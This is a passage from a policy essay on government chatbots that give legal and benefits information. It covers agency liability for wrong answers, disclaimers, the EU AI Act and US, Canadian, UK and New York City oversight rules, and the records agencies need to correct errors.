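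The U.S. Supreme Court also worried that making the government liable would produce "not more reliable advice, but less advice". It reasoned that agencies would cut back the information they gave, and that people who could not afford private advisers would lose the most. The objection is serious, since an agency could easily protect itself by having its chatbot decline every difficult question. But the Court was thinking of hundreds of thousands of employees, and no agency could check everything they said. An agency can test a chatbot before the public uses it. Even so, a chatbot can repeat one mistake many times, so holding the agency to its chatbot's answers could be expensive.

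### What a disclaimer can do

In *Automated Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky (2023) studied the chatbots and other automated tools that American federal agencies used to explain the law, and interviewed the officials who ran them. All the officials agreed that users could not legally rely on the answers, and some thought that users didn't rely on them in practice. Yet one of these officials acknowledged that the agency's tool had no general disclaimer telling users so. None of the agencies kept a public archive of old answers, so users could not look up an answer they had received after it changed.

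The tools gave only prewritten answers that staff had vetted, and one official was confident that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate". But Blank and Osofsky found answers that left out exceptions or presented unsettled law as clear. They argue that such guidance binds most people in practice, because most have no lawyer to tell them that the law differs. By then Emma, the US immigration service's chatbot, had answered more than 35 million inquiries.

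They propose different protection for different kinds of answer. If a tool gives everyone the same statement, people should be able to hold the agency to it unless it conflicts with the law. If the answer depends on facts the user enters, it should not bind the agency, because the user may enter false ones. In both cases, a person who reasonably relied on the answer should be able to use it as a defence against penalties. The student would still owe the $400, but not a fine for failing to report it.

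This distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot that composes its answers, because two people who ask the same question may receive different wording. Most of its answers would probably protect users only against penalties. The student would also need to show that she left out her wages because of the chatbot's answer. TaxProf Blog (2025), in an essay on Blank and Osofsky's later book, raises the question of what counts as reliance on informal guidance. If a friend had already told the student that she was exempt, it would be hard to tell whether she relied on the chatbot.

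The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements to agencies' procedures, commissioned the study and adopted a more cautious position. ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) recommends that agencies consider whether good-faith reliance should be a defence and announce their decision prominently. An agency that reserves the right to depart from what its chatbot told someone should tell users so, including in the written record of the conversation. If a tool learns to give different answers over time, the agency should publish how it learns and how staff maintain it. Agencies can decline to follow these recommendations.

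Disclaimers often warn that an answer may be wrong without explaining who bears the loss. When people first open GOV.UK Chat, it shows a warning that it may make mistakes and a reminder to check its answers. Such a warning may lead some people to open the official page, but it does not state whether the government would penalise them for following a wrong answer.

The most useful warning for the student would be specific: "This applies only if you study full-time. If you study part-time, report your wages." She can check that condition against her own situation, which she can't do with a general warning that "answers may be inaccurate." The agency should also state in the warning whether it will waive penalties for people who follow the chatbot's advice in good faith.

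### What the rules require in December 2026

None of the binding rules below generally requires a person to review a chatbot's answers, or changes to the chatbot, if it only gives information. Most of the stricter rules apply to systems that help make decisions about people.

| Rule | Does it cover a chatbot that only gives information? | Checkpoint required | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50: telling people that they face a machine | Yes, unless this is obvious | None | Since 2 August 2026 |
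| EU AI Act, Article 14: human oversight | Usually not, because it covers only "high-risk" systems | People must be able to oversee the system and stop it during use | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding on benefits |
| EU AI Act, Article 15: feedback loops | Usually not, for the same reason | None named, but the developer must limit harmful loops | As for Article 14 |
| EU AI Act, Article 43: changes planned in advance | Usually not, for the same reason | An assessment before release, and another after a substantial change that was not planned | As for Article 14 |
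| US memorandum M-25-21 | Only its general duties, such as listing AI uses; usually not its rules for "high-impact" AI | For high-impact AI, testing before release, then monitoring, human oversight and appeals | Issued April 2025; high-impact practices due by April 2026 |
| US memorandum M-25-22 | Yes, if the agency buys it under a covered contract | None, but it limits what the vendor may use for training | New purchases since about October 2025 |
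| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Usually not, because it covers administrative decisions and related assessments | A person makes the final decision at the two highest impact levels | In force; last major changes June 2025 |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Yes, for central government bodies within its scope | None, but the body must publish a record | In force |
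| UK government's AI Playbook | Yes, as guidance | Full testing before release and regular checks afterwards | Since February 2025 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act on 8 July to postpone its strictest rules. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the rules on uses listed in the Act's third annex. That list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits.

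A program that approves benefits claims clearly falls into that category, while a page of general advice clearly does not. A chatbot that asks about a person's wages and hours and then tells them whether they qualify is harder to classify. Its status depends largely on whether the authority intends it to evaluate eligibility or only to explain the rules. The Act exempts some systems that do only preparatory work, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, according to the text in *CHAPTER III*, a copy of this part of the Act from the law firm Hannes Snellman. A provider that considers a listed system exempt must record its reasons before releasing the system.

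For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on its output, ignore that output, and stop the system. It requires that oversight be possible but does not specify how many errors overseers must catch.

Article 15 covers systems that keep learning after release. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs affect what it later learns from or uses as input. If the benefits chatbot saved its own answer about summer wages and later used it as an example, an omission in that answer could spread to new ones. Developers must remove or reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding back, and must deal with any loops that remain. But the article does not require staff to approve each lesson, and an answer that is wrong for everyone may not be "biased" in the Act's sense. In the Act's preamble, legislators describe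 monitoring after release as key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn.

Article 43 offers a way to approve automatic changes without reviewing each one. A high-risk system must pass an assessment before release and a new one after any substantial modification. If the provider described a change in advance and the first assessment covered it, the change does not count as a substantial modification. A provider might specify, for example, that a model will train every week only on conversations that experts have labelled, and that software will block any version that fails a fixed test. Staff would then approve the limits on learning instead of each change. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, which is a weaker check than approval by an independent examiner.

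EU governments already have to tell people when they are talking to a machine. Providers must also mark artificially generated text in a form that software can detect, though neither duty makes an answer more accurate. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the marking duty can cover chatbot responses, and systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

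In the United States, M-25-21 reserves its strictest practices for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people, such as their access to government services. An agency could reasonably exclude a chatbot that explains forms from this group. Classification will become harder if America.gov begins to handle applications and renewals in 2027, as planned. An answer that wrongly stopped a person from renewing could affect their income even if no official made a decision.

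M-25-22 comes closest to regulating the selection checkpoint. It requires contracts to permanently bar vendors from using non-public agency data, or the system's outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. This should stop a vendor from training its next commercial model on claimants' conversations. The agency can still train its own model on them, or pay the vendor to train one that only the agency uses. The contract should also define "agency data" to include everything the public types, the ratings, and any summaries that software makes from them.

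Canada's Directive sorts systems into four levels by their possible impact and requires a person to make the final decision at the top two. AI Answers and Charlie only explain rules, so they would normally fall outside the Directive. It may therefore not cover a wrong answer given to thousands of taxpayers, because each of them decides what to report, even though it covers minor automated decisions.

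The British government's AI Playbook deals with chatbots more directly. It says staff cannot check each answer when users expect an immediate reply, so teams should exercise human control through thorough testing and regular checks of the live service. The Government Digital Service runs GOV.UK Chat this way. But the Playbook is guidance, not law, and it does not set an error rate at which a team must close a topic.

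The published record for GOV.UK Chat shows how little a transparency rule can require. Under "human review", DSIT describes users checking the pages linked to their answers. It doesn't mention the experts who score conversations there, although other parts of the record mention manual evaluation. Under "appeals and review", DSIT notes that the tool makes no decisions. The record usefully names the exact version of the language model, but it dates from October 2025, so it cannot show which version answered a person in September 2026.

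### How New York City carried out its rules

Rules also depend on officials to put them into practice. In 2023 New York's State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, found that city agencies had no common rules for using AI and made three recommendations. A follow-up report on 27 August 2026 found that the city had carried out each one only in part. According to Smart Cities Dive, the city's technology office, OTI, had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools, or its procedures for checking data quality and monitoring accuracy and bias.

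Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that some risk assessments were voluntary and that the city relied on agencies to report their own AI tools. The city had no complete list of those tools and no formal process for the public to raise concerns. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, meant to create such a process, was due by June. City Hall had budgeted for six posts but had announced little else about the office's work.

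The city had made some progress, including guidance on generative AI and a steering committee, and the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) pointed out that its March 2026 report listed a record number of algorithmic tools. But OTI's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025) had said in October 2025 that new or updated policies would appear "imminently", and six months later the state's auditors found important parts of the framework unfinished.

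The follow-up examined how the city governs AI in general and did not measure whether better rules would have prevented particular wrong answers. OTI reviewed the MyCity chatbot every week without a finished citywide standard, and the New York City Comptroller, a separate official, found the wider MyCity project poorly managed. The state has similar trouble overseeing its own use of AI. Zou (2026), in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, found that only 13 of about 100 state agencies had publicly reported AI that could directly affect the public. A law requiring review of every public chatbot will achieve little if the government does not know which chatbots it has.

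### Should the law fix the checkpoint or the result?

One approach is for the law to require a specific review step, such as a named official's approval of every change to a benefits chatbot. An inspector can easily verify this by asking for the signature, whereas results are much harder to inspect because many wrong answers draw no complaint. The rule also applies before anyone loses money, and managers cannot drop it when they are busy.

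But a signature shows only that somebody approved the change. Green presents evidence that people often oversee algorithms badly, which is a reason to reject any rule that treats a reviewer's presence as proof of safety. A fixed checkpoint can also work for one kind of adaptation but miss another. For example, approving each release does not cover the notes that a chatbot makes about individual users. If the law required approval of every answer, agencies with large chatbots would have to shut them down or hire hundreds of reviewers.

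The law could instead set a maximum rate of serious errors and require agencies to compensate people for the errors that still occur. Agencies could then choose the cheapest checks that worked, and change them as the technology improved. But compensation usually depends on people making claims. Moffatt kept a screenshot and pursued the airline for months over a few hundred dollars, and many people would have given up.

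Suppose a fault costs 300 people $400 each, but only one in 20 realises that the chatbot caused the loss and claims compensation. The agency pays $6,000 for $120,000 of harm. A better audit that prevented the fault for $20,000 would be well worth the money to the public, but an agency that considered only its own costs would not buy it. Where the law bars claims altogether, as it often does for federal advice in the United States, the financial incentive to prevent such faults disappears.

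A mixed rule would avoid the worst problems of requiring approval for every change and of leaving review entirely to the agency. The law could require every agency to measure serious errors in a random sample, publish the rate, and withdraw a faulty answer within a fixed time of learning about it. It could require approval before release only for changes to what people must do or may receive, where a single mistake can do serious harm and an expert can check the text. The agency could decide when to review other changes. It would also have to look for people its chatbot had misled, instead of waiting for them to complain.

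### The records needed to put things right

An agency can do this only if it has kept the right records. Suppose a routine update on 1 September brings back a stored answer with last year's earnings limit, and an adviser notices on 15 September. By then, the chatbot has had 2,800 conversations about the earnings rule, about 560 of them with students.

| Record | What it should include | What staff can do with it |
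|---|---|---|
| Version | The model, instructions, search settings and stored answers in use, with the time of each change | Find when the fault began and restore a safe version |
| Source | The exact passage that the model received and its date, as well as a link | Tell an outdated source from a model that misread a correct one |
| Answer | The user's question and the full reply, with the time | Confirm what the agency told the person |
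| Reviewer | Who approved the change or answer, what they saw and what they decided | Find out why the check failed, and recheck similar approvals |
| People affected | Conversations that used the faulty text, and contact details if the user chose to leave them | Warn people and correct their cases |

A link alone is not an adequate record of the source, because the page may have changed since the conversation. The agency also needs to record who is responsible for noticing changes in the law. In Blank and Osofsky's interviews with federal officials, it was not always clear who had this job.

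Deletion rules can defeat all of this. If the agency compares claimants' reports with employers' records once a year, it may not ask a student about her July wages until more than 12 months after she used the chatbot. By then, it would have deleted the conversation under either a 90-day or a 12-month rule. The agency can keep its version history and old official texts for several years because they contain no personal data. It can also let the student download a copy of the conversation with the date and time, as ACUS recommends.

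Anyone can edit a downloaded copy, so the agency needs a way to check it. Software can calculate a short code from the text of the conversation, then delete the text and keep only the code. If the student later submits her copy, staff run the same calculation, and a changed word will produce a different code. The copy should include a long random number so that nobody can work out a short conversation by guessing its words until the codes match.

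Finding the people affected is harder when they used the chatbot anonymously. The agency could let users leave contact details, stored apart from the log, so that it can notify them if it later corrects their answer. If a quarter of the 560 students accepted, the agency could reach 140 of them. For the other 420, it could publish a dated correction and search its own benefit records for students whose wages fell between the old and new limits.

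The agency's options then depend on whether the mistake left students underpaid or overpaid. If the limit has risen since last year, some students will have reported wages that they could have left out, and the agency may be able to pay them what the law already allows. If the chatbot told part-time students to leave out wages that they had to report, the agency may have no power to let them keep the overpayment. It could still waive penalties for every part-time student who failed to report wages while the fault lasted, without asking each to prove that they had used the chatbot. This would also benefit some who never used it, but the agency would avoid hundreds of disputes over who had relied on the chatbot's answers.
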